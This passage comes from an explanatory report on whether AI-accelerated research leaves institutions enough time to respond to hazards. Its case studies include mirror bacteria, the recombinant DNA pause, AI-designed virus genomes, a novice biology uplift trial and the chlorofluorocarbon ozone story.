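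The reply also has a problem with speed, because defences have to diffuse too, and many of the places that need them, such as hospitals, schools and power grids, adopt new technology slowly. Resilience also requires many agencies and firms to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the US federal government is good at this. If they are right about slow diffusion, an attacker may be ready years before the defenders. They accept that testing models before release, done well, could give defenders more time, so their disagreement with supporters of early restriction is partly about how much delay is justified.

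### Harms slower than the spread

Slow deployment also fails to protect people if the harm takes even longer to appear, because the time left to act is the time the technology takes to become entrenched minus the time its harm takes to show. Even if a technology took 40 years to become entrenched, as slowly as electricity spread, institutions that need six years to respond would be too late for a harm that appeared as slowly as that of leaded petrol.

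A harm can also stay hidden because nobody can prove its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this problem themselves when they compare cars with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually establish whether the car was at fault, and if it was, its maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still dispute which social ills social media causes, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble social media in this way.

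They propose collecting evidence early, requiring companies to be open about what they are doing, and building institutions that can react to surprises. In the 2025 guide, they say they should have made clearer that resilience matters for gradual harms as well as catastrophes. These measures would help with a harm that leaves early traces, if someone looks for them, but if a harm leaves none, people would have to find the danger before it shows up in use.

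## Fourth view: AI can reveal hazards sooner and speed up defences

The fourth view is that AI can ease the information problem by revealing hazards sooner, and can also help people build defences before a danger arrives. If AI speeds up research in general, it should also speed up research into hazards. In the window model, people had 29 years to act instead of 20 when only hazard research ran ten times faster.

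One gain would come from records that nobody has had time to read. Suppose a new additive raises the yearly rate of a kidney disease from 10 to 13 cases in every 10,000 people. Doctors who follow 5,000 exposed people expect 5 cases a year and see 6 or 7, which could easily be chance. If an AI system reads the medical notes of 500,000 exposed people, it finds about 650 cases where researchers expected 500, an excess that chance would almost never produce. The disease takes just as long to develop, but researchers notice the increase sooner. Much of the delay over leaded petrol was also a delay in noticing the harm, because the makers of leaded petrol paid for the research.

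AI can also look for hazards before first use, for example by predicting from a molecule's structure whether it is toxic or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Changing the order of inventions

Early warning is more useful if people can act on it by changing which technology arrives first. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended doing this. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 working paper, *Differential technology development*, and renamed it in the 2024 journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They recommend delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it or can replace dangerous ones. Their main example is low-emission energy. The gene therapy examples in the table are this report's own.

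| Kind of technology | Energy | Gene therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Coal-fired power stations | Viruses engineered to enter human cells more easily |
| Risk-reducing: makes the technology safer | Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at the chimney | Changes that stop those viruses from multiplying |
| Risk-reducing: protects people from the harm | Sea walls | Tests that detect a new virus early |
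| Substitute | Solar panels | Fat particles that carry genes without a virus |

A research funder would first list the technologies that affect a particular risk and work out which raise it and which lower it. The funder would then pay for protective technologies and substitutes, while regulators held back the dangerous ones until those were ready. Sandbrink et al. also see a role for charities and companies. They acknowledge that this approach depends on predicting technologies' effects and being able to change when they arrive, and conclude that both are sometimes possible.

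Their model case is fairly easy because scientists understood the harm from coal long before solar panels became cheap. The funder may not know which column of the table a new substance belongs in.

When research is faster, bringing a defence forward by a few months can achieve more. If a dangerous technology takes 12 years to develop and the defence against it takes 14, people have no protection for two years. If both are developed ten times faster, the gap shrinks to about ten weeks. A funder could then get the defence ready first by bringing it forward three months, whereas at the old pace it would have had to bring it forward by more than two years.

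### Who would build the defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version that relies less on governments. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called it d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic". Engineers and investors would choose to develop inventions that make defence easier rather than attack. To protect against pandemics, for example, he wanted better air filtering and faster testing. He preferred defences that work without a central authority because he worried that a government or company strong enough to control dangerous technology could itself become a danger.

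Buterin accepted in a 2025 follow-up that building defences might be too slow on its own. He suggested making those who build or use AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give defenders time to catch up.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends speeding up three groups of AI tools. The first would help people foresee problems and check facts, the second would help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, and the third would target particular dangers, for example by detecting new pathogens or automating AI safety research.

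Specialists in each field would first collect examples of good work and devise ways to grade a system's performance. Engineers would then adapt existing AI models to the task. Meanwhile, supporters would persuade AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for these tools, and would prepare the institutions that need to use them. Forethought stresses that a small group can do much of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires agreement.

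Forethought expects to bring the most profitable tools forward by a few weeks or months and neglected ones by perhaps years, but not decades, because companies will build most valuable tools anyway. Some of the tools are also dangerous. Software that helps people coordinate could help a small group seize power, and a tool for making binding commitments could help someone make credible threats.

### Simulating a future technology

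Some harms, like those of smartphone use on the road, depend on how people behave. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose simulating a future technology and running experiments on how people respond to it, as one way out of Collingridge's dilemma. Experimenters assign volunteers to different versions of the future and measure their choices. They can describe the technology in a written story, build a fake phone app, use virtual reality, or have a hidden person control a robot.

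The three researchers had already done this with driverless cars. In six online studies published in 2016, they asked people how a car should behave if it had to either sacrifice its passenger or kill several pedestrians. Participants approved of cars that would save the most lives and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers. They also opposed a law requiring cars to save the most lives, and were less willing to buy a car under such a law. The researchers warned that the law might lead to more deaths by delaying the spread of a safer kind of car. Their later Moral Machine experiment collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world and found large differences between cultures.

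These studies reached policymakers before many driverless cars were on the road. But by 2024 the company Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. Taxi passengers do not buy the car, so it is unclear how far the answers about buying apply to taxis.

Rahwan and colleagues identify three threats to the method. First, the real technology may differ from the simulated one. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology then developed in other directions. Second, participants may misjudge how they would react. Third, society may change before the technology arrives. Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise studying technologies that already have at least a small working prototype, and effects that appear during an experiment. This excludes slow harms such as the effect of leaded petrol on children.

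### How good AI forecasters are

AI systems can also estimate the probability of future events. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them with ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 1,000 questions about events that have not yet happened, so no model can have read the answers. The questions are drawn automatically from prediction markets and public data. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, answered 200 of them.

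The institute grades forecasters by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat every AI model. In October 2025, after an adjustment for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These are roughly the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 72 per cent and 68 per cent, respectively. By then, many models had passed the public's median forecast. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

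The models are scored only on questions whose answers are known, so their record is mainly on events weeks or months ahead. Nobody can check quickly whether they can predict well that an additive will harm children in thirty years. Somebody also has to ask the right question. For example, a forecaster in 1960 could have answered thousands of questions about refrigerators without anyone asking about the ozone layer.

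For shorter questions, AI forecasters are cheaper than experts. An AI forecaster can reconsider 10,000 questions every morning, which no panel of experts could do. It could watch for evidence that would trigger a conditional commitment, such as a sign that an amateur could soon make a dangerous substance.

### How speed can lower total risk

One argument is that AI can help defences keep pace with hazards. Another is that faster progress can be safer even without special help for defences, because people spend less time in danger.

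This view relies on a distinction Bostrom made in *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition, and step risk arises each time people take a dangerous step. For example, keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch adds state risk every year, while the first test of a new kind of bomb carries step risk. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slowing down AI adds months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. During a pause there is no step risk, but state risk continues to build up.

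In an example with hypothetical numbers, existing weapons carry a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until ten new inventions make the world safe. At the ordinary pace, the ten inventions take 50 years. Each invention also carries its own 1 per cent risk of catastrophe.

| Pace | Years in danger | State risk, added up | Step risk, added up | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the ordinary pace | 100 | 20% | 10% | 26% |
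| Ordinary | 50 | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Ten times faster | 5 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten times faster, with hurried steps at 3% each | 5 | 1% | 30% | 27% |

The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the two risks. This is a little lower than H because a catastrophe can happen only once. Speeding up makes this world safer as long as it does not raise the risk of each invention above about 1.9 per cent.

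*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) turns this into an economic theory of catastrophes that would end civilisation or ruin it permanently. If the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, total risk is the yearly risk at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, added up across all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, which lowers total risk if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, disaster is certain at any speed, so faster progress cannot make it more likely. Stopping at a risky level would also lead to disaster eventually, because the risk would recur every year.

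They then add a government that can give up some consumption for safety, by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. In their numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, x halves, and the risk becomes 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of what it was. A society can therefore buy safety with its growing wealth.

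A government that makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety lets risk rise while people are poor, then cuts it once extra consumption matters less to them than survival. Faster growth makes that happen sooner. Expecting a richer future also makes the government more careful now, because there is more to lose. Civilisation can last only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, standard economic estimates suggest that it does.

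The gain from speed in their example is small. They set the present risk at 0.1 per cent a year, which gives civilisation about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the pattern clear, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

For step risk, speed can raise or lower the total risk. If researchers run twice as many experiments a year and the yearly risk doubles, the total over the whole series stays the same. If the yearly risk quadruples, the total doubles. Good policy can make speed safer here too, because some protection covers many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses costs the same whether one laboratory or ten are operating, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

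The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and could easily be high. But a passage by the same authors, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says that growth raises step risk if the yearly risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments.

### When the response cannot keep up

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the government knows the yearly risk at each level of technology and adjusts its policy immediately. In the window model's terms, it has no information problem and a response time of zero.

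The result can change if a government needs six years to adopt the right policy. At the ordinary pace, a society might spend 20 years at one level of technology, so the policy would protect people for 14 of them. At ten times the pace, the society would pass through that level in two years, and the policy would arrive four years after the danger it was written for had passed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example of this problem, in which protection improves on a fixed schedule while technology speeds up. The yearly risk starts at 1 per cent, and after t years protection has divided it by (1 + t)². If technology multiplies the risk by the square root of (1 + t), the total risk over all future time is only about 2 per cent. If technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the yearly risk still falls, but so slowly that the chance of disaster is about 17 per cent after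 a century and 46 per cent after a thousand years, and approaches certainty over time.

Supporters of this view reply that slowing down lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Such a failure can happen when technology speeds up but policymaking does not. If technology moves ten times faster and governments still need six years to make policy, their policies stay out of date for as long as that pace lasts. Triggers agreed in advance would help only with dangers foreseen at the time.

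Another assumption is that a single government weighs safety against consumption, which does not hold when states are rivals. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that policy may be far from optimal, and call for more research on how governments get policy wrong.

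A delay can also lower step risk if people use it to build protection. Gan calculates this for an AI company whose computing power quadruples every year. The company first spends all of it on safety research and then follows its original development path. If it starts that path a year late, it needs only an eighth of its computing power for research that would originally have taken half, so it can spend much of the rest on safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both a deadline and a limit on monthly risk, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. The plan reduces the value of the company's services over five years by 13 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is much less productive, no delay that meets the deadline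 keeps the monthly risk under the limit.

### Attackers, false alarms and delivery

Tools for building defences can also help attackers. A program that predicts which mutations let a virus escape a vaccine is useful to vaccine designers and to anyone who wants such a virus. Defenders have to protect every hospital and water system, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Giving defenders the program first helps until attackers can get a copy or build their own.

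Buterin's approach offers a better reply for some dangers. An air filter in a school removes both natural and engineered viruses, and nobody can use it to infect people. Such defences give rivals less to steal, but they do not exist for every danger.

A warning also has to persuade people, and Clark and Henderson's warnings about leaded petrol failed to do so. AI may not help if the people it warns have reasons to ignore the warning.

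Regulators may have good reasons not to act on an AI system's warnings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new products are dangerous, and the system catches nine of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones. It flags 9 + 99 = 108 products, of which only about one in twelve is dangerous. Banning all 108 would keep 99 safe products off the market, but ignoring the warnings because most are wrong would let all ten dangerous products through. Testing the 108 in a laboratory is more sensible, since it takes about a ninth of the work of testing everything and misses only one dangerous product. This requires a rule that a warning triggers a test, and money to pay for the tests.

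Defences also take time to build and distribute. In the earlier example, the dangerous technology took 12 years and the defence 14. If 11 of those 14 years are research and three are factories and delivery, then speeding up research alone tenfold means the dangerous technology arrives in 1.2 years and the defence in 4.1. People then go without protection for 2.9 years instead of two, even though research on both sped up equally.

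Governments can shorten that gap by building factories early, or by installing general protection before anyone knows the specific threat. Air filters and stocks of masks work against many viruses, so they need much less foresight than a vaccine. They cost money every year, even when nothing happens, and richer societies can afford them more easily. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that, in standard economic models, societies gradually put more weight on safety relative to growth. Whether they would do so before the first disaster depends on how much they trust warnings about it.

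## Can a hazard be recognised before the thing exists? The test in biotechnology

People who hold the second view doubt that a warning can come early enough to be useful, while those who hold the fourth expect AI to bring warnings sooner. They disagree about how much anyone can know about a technology before it exists. Biotechnology is a test case, because since 2024 a group of biologists has been trying to prevent the creation of an organism that does not yet exist.

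### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Every known organism uses the same set, with proteins made of left-handed amino acids and DNA made with right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms. Evolution cannot produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once, but scientists might one day build one.

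Mirror molecules on their own are useful. The body's enzymes don't break them down easily, so drugs that contain them can last longer. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026), more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid.

The same durability once made a whole mirror organism look attractive. In their 2012 book *Regenesis*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested that such an organism could live isolated from the rest of life, without affecting other organisms or catching their diseases. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes this enthusiasm and the overlooked danger of an organism that copies itself and that nothing else can break down.

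In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a grant to researchers who hoped to build mirror cells but later changed their minds, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The same year, the charity Open Philanthropy began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, to study biological risks that included mirror life, as Ornes describes in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026).

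The warning came five years later, when Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. Esvelt and Church were among the 38 authors. Some of the group had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

The argument starts from the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shapes. In experiments, mirror proteins were hard to cut up, a step that normally precedes an immune response, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed their host, whether a person,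 an animal or a plant.

Outside the body, the viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species.

They did not think safeguards would solve this. Engineers could make the bacterium depend on a substance found only in the laboratory, but evolution or a mistake might undo that, and someone else could remove the safeguard on purpose. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. A 2026 introduction for microbiologists, *Microbial Primer*, reaches the same conclusion about containment and treatment.

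Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was "at least a decade away" and would take large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that nobody create it, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that funders refuse to support the work and that governments prevent anyone from making a few key components, such as a complete mirror genome. They did not ask for new limits on mirror molecules for medicine.

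### How much they could know

Adamala and colleagues could reason this far without a specimen because the parts of a mirror organism already exist. Immunologists can study how the body reacts to a mirror protein, and ecologists know what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Nobody in 1925 had equivalent evidence for leaded petrol, because the unknown was how decades of breathing small doses would affect a whole population.

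The reasoning is still not proof. Notes from an expert meeting held by the UK Government Office for Science in January 2025 recorded that many of the risks would remain unknown unless somebody made the organism, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Asimov Press points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

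Collingridge's information problem therefore makes it hard to prove that mirror bacteria would be dangerous before they exist, but much less hard to suspect it. Whether suspicion justifies control depends on what people would give up. Here they would give up little, because, according to Adamala and colleagues, the molecules a mirror bacterium might manufacture can be made in other ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this case with nuclear weapons, which already existed when scientists raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage.

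That contrast may be too comforting. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that some states or groups might try to create a mirror organism because they reject the warnings or believe they could control it as a weapon. They also expect few reliable early warning signs and think containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. RAND, the research institute that published the strategy, adds that the usual approach of watching a technology and managing its harms as they appear does not apply. That approach is close to Collingridge's own remedy, though his advice to avoid irreversible steps also supports prevention.

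### The response so far

Scientists and officials met several times in 2025, including at a Carnegie workshop in May, a conference in Paris in June and a technical workshop in Manchester in September. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations that September. The International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, joined the calls for a global moratorium. Another meeting followed in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026.

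The strongest measure came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. A footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms as an example. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

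The policy has two large gaps. It governs only researchers and institutions that receive federal money, and according to another footnote, stopping everyone else would need new legislation. It also does not cover purely computational work unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved, so a researcher may design a dangerous organism with software but may not use federal funds to make it. There is also no binding global ban.

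Some scientists think the warnings about mirror life are premature. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* (2024) that mirror bacteria would be at a competitive disadvantage, and he questioned raising the alarm so early. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reported in *Mirror Life* (2025) that some researchers questioned calling for moratoriums before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible.

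Ellington has a point about competition, since a mirror bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients found in nature. Adamala and colleagues answer that mirror and ordinary bacteria can both live on some common nutrients that have no handedness, and that freedom from predators might make up for the nutrients a mirror bacterium can't use. Nobody can settle this disagreement by experiment without taking the risk they are debating.

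An early warning does little harm if it stops only work that nobody needs, but it does much more if governments interpret it too broadly. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that the discussion has focused on dangers and neglected possible benefits. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers a few narrow red lines to sweeping global rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Scientists have not agreed on where to draw these lines, because the research that leads towards a mirror bacterium also leads to useful drugs.

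### Has AI brought it closer?

Published estimates of when mirror bacteria could be created have hardly changed. Two members of the original group wrote in Think Global Health that it could be possible within 10 to 30 years, and Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* attributes a similar range to most experts. *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, still gives a minimum of a decade. (The Straits Times dates the brief to March 2026, GESDA to 2025.) In July 2026, Kalra and colleagues gave a timeframe of "the next few decades".

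These ranges are too wide to show a modest speedup. If the work needed twenty years in December 2024 and progress did not speed up, about eighteen years would now remain, but a forecast of one to three decades covers both figures. A repeated estimate of "at least a decade" may mean that progress was slow, or only that people copied the earlier figure.

Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, assembled from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times stresses that SpudCell is neither mirror life nor alive in the usual sense, and does not credit AI for it. In an essay published in January 2026, Amodei, whose company sells AI, argued that an AI model more capable than any then available could considerably shorten the path to a mirror bacterium.

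The window model shows how large a speedup would matter. Because the hazard lies in the design, control has to come before the first organism exists. Suppose the warning came ten years before then and institutions needed the invented figure of six years to respond. They would have four years to spare. If AI made the remaining research about 1.7 times faster, it would take about six years, leaving no margin.

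Some responses may take less than six years and others more. The American funding rule took 19 months. A treaty that also binds private laboratories and rival states could easily take more than a decade, so Kalra and colleagues want governments to begin legislation and diplomacy with China now, at the same time. If governments do so, the warning will give them nearly the full head start that the model requires when research speeds up.

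### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists had stopped work on a suspected hazard once before, in research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy it, and some biologists worried that bacteria able to live in the human gut might end up carrying genes from a tumour virus or for making a toxin.

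In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, several of whom worked with recombinant DNA themselves, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. It began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

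The rules loosened because of new evidence. In a worst-case test, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Thousands of ordinary experiments also passed without a known outbreak.

Acting before there was proof of harm did have drawbacks. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert went to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, because American rules required stricter containment than Harvard could offer. The attempt failed. Genentech, a young Californian company, succeeded first by using synthetic DNA, which the rules restricted much less.

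The pause and the rules may also have harmed patients. Until 1985, doctors treated some children who grew too slowly with growth hormone extracted from the glands of dead people, and some batches carried Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. More than a hundred people in France died of it, most of them treated between 1983 and 1985. Bacteria carrying recombinant DNA can make the hormone without that danger, and American regulators approved this version in October 1985. If the pause and the rules delayed it by a year or two, they contributed to some of those deaths. Nobody knows whether they delayed it, because companies had other problems to solve too.

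The decision to pause was easy to reverse, though, and only the lost time could not be recovered. Researchers could run every postponed experiment later, and the authorities relaxed the rules within about two years of writing them.

The pause fits the economists' case for waiting, because people learned more during it and changed their policy in response. Learning this way would be harder with mirror life. The equivalent of the mouse test would require a mirror bacterium, so evidence for lifting a ban would have to come from indirect work, such as studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues support such research as long as nobody builds the organism or its key components.

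Asilomar also shows that control of a technology depends heavily on who has to agree. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the small community of researchers could debate the danger without much inflammatory rhetoric, and that decisions by public funders influence privately funded scientists too. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with accidents, which the people who might cause them wanted to avoid.

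The worst-case test helps a little with Parson's doubt about whether the good outcome shows skill or luck. It suggests that the feared danger was small, and if so, the scientists did not need much of either. But they ran the test after Asilomar, so it cannot show that people had good grounds for letting the work resume in 1975.

### What AI can design

The pause worked when only a few laboratories had the skill to do the experiments. In September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that AI models had written complete genomes for working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The models had learned from natural genomes much as a chatbot learns from text.

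The team tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 of them, about one in eighteen, produced viable viruses. That is a high rate for whole genomes, since a virus usually fails if any one of its essential genes does. But the models could not predict which designs would work, so people still had to make and test them all.

The designs also started from a well-studied natural virus with only 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. The smallest genome scientists have built for a living bacterium is about a hundred times longer. The result shows that AI can speed up one step of the work for a very simple virus, which is far from designing a new kind of cell.

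The developers of these models recognised the danger early. They left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for the first version, which they introduced in early 2024, about a year and a half before anyone reported a working genome written by AI. This precaution stops protecting people if someone undoes it.

Anyone turning a computer design into a living virus usually has to order DNA from a company. Many suppliers screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of known hazards and checking who the customer is. AI-designed proteins have exposed gaps in this screening, which researchers and suppliers have since worked to fix.

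Screening also has legal gaps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (2026) explains that the latest American policy applies to federally funded science and urges Congress to extend it to everyone else. People planning an attack are unlikely to have federal grants, so the policy probably would not cover them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening as only one part of prevention, alongside rules for biological data and AI tools, and has separate chapters on detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and responding to it.

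### What novices can do

Laboratory skill is another barrier, and the third view depends heavily on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI lowers this barrier. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI chatbots. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The team had registered its plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who had used AI.

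Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the workflow (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

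The trial was also too small to rule out a worrying effect on the full workflow. If AI had doubled the success rate, so that ten people completed it instead of five, the result would still have been statistically insignificant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five with groups of this size.

By late 2026 the chatbots in the trial were more than a year old, and AI companies had released much stronger ones. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 systems did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about current systems. It also did not test what AI does for trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked and are the most likely to benefit from a tool that designs genomes.

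### Counting the warnings

Mirror life shows that scientists can sometimes recognise a hazard long before anyone can create it. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing many warnings with the dates when the technologies arrived. The table compares them for six well-known cases.

| Hazard | First prominent warning or precaution | First capability or use | Lead time | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
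| Infected growth hormone from human glands | 1985 | Late 1950s | Over 25 years late | Many deaths |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1973 | About a year late | None known |
| Bird flu altered to spread between mammals | 2011–12 | 2011 | Months late | None known |
| Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population | 2014 | 2015 | Less than a year | None known |
| Virus genomes written by AI | 2024 | 2025 | About a year and a half | None known |
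| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | Mid-2030s or later | Ten years or more | Not yet possible |

Bird flu researchers paused their own work in 2012, after two teams had already made the altered viruses, and the Congressional Research Service traces several later American policies to that pause. Esvelt did better with gene drives, which he had proposed building with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In 2014, before anyone had reported a working CRISPR gene drive, he and his colleagues called for public discussion and rules.

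Three of the six warnings came too late, and only the one about mirror bacteria gave more than the six years that the window model assumes institutions need. Even so, researchers paused their work within months of the late warnings about recombinant DNA and bird flu, because they could stop without waiting for a law. A short lead time can be enough when few people have to agree. People gave all six warnings without any known help from AI, so these cases do not directly support the fourth view on AI's role.

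These six cases cannot show how common early warning is, because famous warnings are easier to find than forgotten ones, and a hazard that nobody has noticed cannot appear in the table. The list also mixes dangers that proved real with some that may not have been real. This matters because scientists who warned about everything would never miss a hazard, but most of their warnings would be useless.

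A fair count would begin with a list of new biological techniques from, say, 1970 to 2010, chosen without regard to what happened later. Historians would search the literature on each for the earliest specific warning, then record when the technique first worked, whether the harm occurred and how long institutions took to act. AI systems could do much of the reading. If most of the real hazards had warnings several years ahead, the fourth view would gain a good deal of support. If most had warnings only months ahead, faster research would leave almost no time to act on them, and prevention would depend on rules that cover whole classes of experiments before anyone has identified a particular danger.

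## Can slow-appearing harm be found faster? The test in chemicals and materials

Biologists could warn about mirror bacteria early because the organism's parts already exist and it would cause harm quickly. The damage from many chemicals, by contrast, takes decades to appear, so a firm can make a substance cheaply and test it for months without seeing any harm. If AI helps laboratories invent ten times as many substances a year, these slow-appearing hazards will arrive ten times as often, and people will wait just as long to learn about each one. Faster research would help only if someone could predict the harm instead of waiting for it.

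### Chlorofluorocarbons

Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, also led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. Refrigerators of the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs did not burn and were hardly toxic. Midgley demonstrated this to an audience of chemists in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later put CFCs in spray cans, air conditioners and plastic foam. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, which compiles producers' figures, lists 544 tonnes of CFC-12 made in 1931, and 812,522 tonnes of CFC-12 and the similar CFC-11 combined in 1974.

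In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFC-11 on a voyage from England to Antarctica and found it in every air sample. The chemist Sherwood Rowland describes what followed in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995). The amount in the atmosphere roughly matched all that factories had ever made, so Rowland asked what would eventually happen to it. Mario Molina joined his laboratory in late 1973 and took up the question.

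They began with the processes that normally clean the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and oxygen compounds react with most molecules that contain hydrogen. None of these processes works on CFCs, which therefore drift upwards for decades. At about 25 to 30 kilometres, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, then gives it up in another reaction. Because this cycle repeats, each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules.

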